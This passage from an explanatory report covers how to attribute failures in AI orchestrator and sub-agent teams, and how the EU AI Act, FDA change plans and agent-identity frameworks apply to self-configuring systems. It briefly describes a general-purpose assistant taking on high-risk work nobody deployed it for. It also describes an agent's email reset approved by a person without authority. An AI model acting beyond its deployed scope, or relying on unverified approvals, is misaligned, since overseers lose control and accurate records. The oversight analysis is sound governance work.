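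A counterfactual rerun creates the missing cases. An engineer restores the run to the moment before the decision, forces the orchestrator to start the reviewer in some continuations and not in others, and compares the results. The engineer needs about 170 continuations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 55% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level. At $0.79 each, AOrchestra's average cost per GAIA question, the 340 continuations would cost about $270 for one decision in one run. The result is an average over possible continuations, so it can't establish what would have happened in the original run.

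Dividing credit among a whole team costs far more. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, credits each member with the average improvement it brings across every order in which the team could form. Suppose a coder alone succeeds 50% of the time, a reviewer alone never does, and together they succeed 70% of the time. The coder adds 50 points if it joins first and 70 if it joins second, which averages 60. The reviewer adds 0 if it joins first and 20 if it joins second, which averages 10. Five sub-agents can form 32 possible teams, so testing each team 170 times would take 5,440 runs and cost about $4,300. Twenty sub-agents can form more than a million teams. Sampling some of the teams reduces the cost, but Zhang considers the method intractable for teams as large as those in commercial products.

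Only one of the 84 works Zhang collected, C3, estimates the effect of individual messages by removing or replacing them. The computation this requires grows with the length of the trace and the number of messages.

To find out with less compute whether the orchestrator or one sub-agent caused a failure, the engineer can rerun only the sub-agent, say 20 times, with the same configuration and a fresh copy of the same files. If it succeeds 19 times, the original failure was probably bad luck. If it fails 19 times, the engineer can change one part of the configuration, such as the brief or the model, and repeat the test. A better result with a clearer brief would suggest that the orchestrator worded the brief badly, while a better result with a stronger model would suggest that it chose too weak a model.

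The shop can respond to some faults without a rerun. For example, if the tests didn't include a refund on a discounted item, the shop should add one, whichever agent wrote the faulty line.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that rank job applicants. The payment-code system repairs software, so it probably isn't high-risk. But suppose the shop buys a similar orchestrator that starts sub-agents to read applications, compare them and propose a shortlist.

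Under the Act, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. These purposes leave open whether a log must include every sub-agent's brief, but it is hard to see how a log without the briefs could serve them, since one sentence in a brief can change how applicants are compared.

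A provider must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, in a process called conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a modification (European Commission, *Article 43*). It exempts changes to a system that continues to learn, if the provider determined those changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such a system as one that automatically adapts how it carries out its functions.

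It is unclear how this applies to an orchestrator. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the think tank CERRE in a series whose supporters included Apple and Microsoft, lists changes that may alter a system's risks. These include new external tools, agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent) and revised system prompts. An orchestrator can change tools and prompts whenever it starts a sub-agent, so under a strict reading every run could require a new assessment.

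On a more workable reading, the system that the provider assessed consists of the orchestrator, its lists of models and tools, and its limits. Choosing a team within those limits is then normal operation. A hiring agent that saves new rules for later sessions looks more like a system that continues to learn, so its provider would have to describe the permitted changes in advance. Using the system to choose existing staff for promotion would probably be a substantial modification unless the first assessment had covered that use.

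Official guidance on agents is thin. *EU AI Act FAQ*, a summary, quotes the Commission as saying that the Act's existing definitions cover AI agents. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes draft guidelines from May 2026, not strictly binding, on which systems are high-risk. CERRE wrote in June 2026 that guidelines on substantial modification were still to come. It also describes a case that the Act handles badly, in which a company gives its staff a general-purpose assistant and the assistant, on its own, takes on high-risk work that nobody deployed it to do. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but here no person made that change.

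*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the high-risk rules but did not change the three provisions on logs, modifications and reassessment. It also lists "Agentic AI" among the emerging technologies for which an assessment body can seek official designation.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definition of substantial modification, Article 3(23) | 2 February 2025 |
| New assessment after such a modification, Article 43(4) | 2 August 2026 |
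| Logs, Article 12, for listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Logs, Article 12, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 43 keeps the Act's general starting date because the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 43 is in Section 5. It has little practical effect yet, since the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements start later. Most systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers of self-configuring systems will therefore also need to know whether a model-written configuration counts as a design change.

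### Approving a range of configurations

US medical device law has a more developed way to approve changes in advance. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In its guidance, the FDA asks for three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software detects fractures might plan to retrain it on new X-rays, and state which data it will use and what accuracy the new version must reach. The company can then release that version without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

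The EU has a similar exemption for changes determined in advance. The FDA reviews the plan itself, but for hiring systems and most other listed uses, Article 43 has the provider carry out the assessment internally. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider could describe a hiring system so broadly that few later changes would be unforeseen, and no outside body would have to agree to the description beforehand.

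An orchestrator also makes changes much faster than such plans assume. The fracture company can test each new version before releasing it, whereas the payment-code orchestrator may design a new team and start it within seconds. The reviewer therefore has to approve the orchestrator and its limits, test them on a sample of tasks, and rely on automatic checks for each new team.

Approving limits in advance works well for properties the harness can enforce. The shop's owner could approve three model versions, at most five sub-agents, edits only in the payment folder, and tools for reading, editing and testing. If the harness and the tools work as intended, the owner can then know that no sub-agent can query the order database without inspecting any of the roughly eight million possible combinations.

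Testing can only estimate how often the patches are correct. 300 test runs without a faulty patch are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but they may miss a team within the approved range that produces faulty patches. Suppose the orchestrator picks a certain team once in 500 runs and that team always gets the tax wrong. The chance that 300 runs never include it is 0.998<sup>300</sup>, or about 55%. If new kinds of complaint later lead the orchestrator to pick that team more often, the failure rate will rise even though the orchestrator stays within the approved range.

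Mandl and colleagues' gated stages have the same structure. If acceptable results still differ too much, they suggest narrowing the permitted variation, moving some decisions into fixed rules, comparing several runs or adding human review. For the shop, the approval should also lapse if someone adds a tool, a provider replaces a model, or the orchestrator rewrites its standing instruction.

Approving a separate range for each agent is not enough, because changing one agent can affect the others. CERRE imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates the risk of surgery, and two others use its score to advise on anaesthetic and to set alarms on the ward. An update made under an approved plan makes the score more accurate for elderly patients. The two systems that use the score now receive values unlike those their makers tested them on, so they may perform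 worse even though nobody has changed them. In the payment-code system, a new model for one sub-agent could change the reports that every other agent relies on. The owner has to test the whole team again, even if the new model was on the approved list.

### Who acted, and on whose authority

If 30 sub-agents all use the owner's account, the database log will attribute every query to the owner. Shapira and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity, authorisation and security as priorities. In a concept paper from the same month, NIST sought comments on how organisations should identify agents, handle the authority people delegate to them, and keep logs that nobody can alter, but it did not set requirements.

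Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, gives more definite advice. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and data in advance and deciding which actions need a person's approval. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. As a rule of thumb, an agent should have no more permissions than the person who authorised it, and the organisation should record the delegation. In the shop, the database log would then identify the sub-agent, and the parent entries in the trace would link it to the orchestrator and the owner.

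The people who give approvals also need verified identities. A researcher with no authority over the account approved the agent Ash's email reset, but a log that recorded only "approved by a human" would have made the reset look legitimate. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating the name an agent sees in a chat as proof of authority. The harness should check the approver's account and permissions itself, and record both with the approval.
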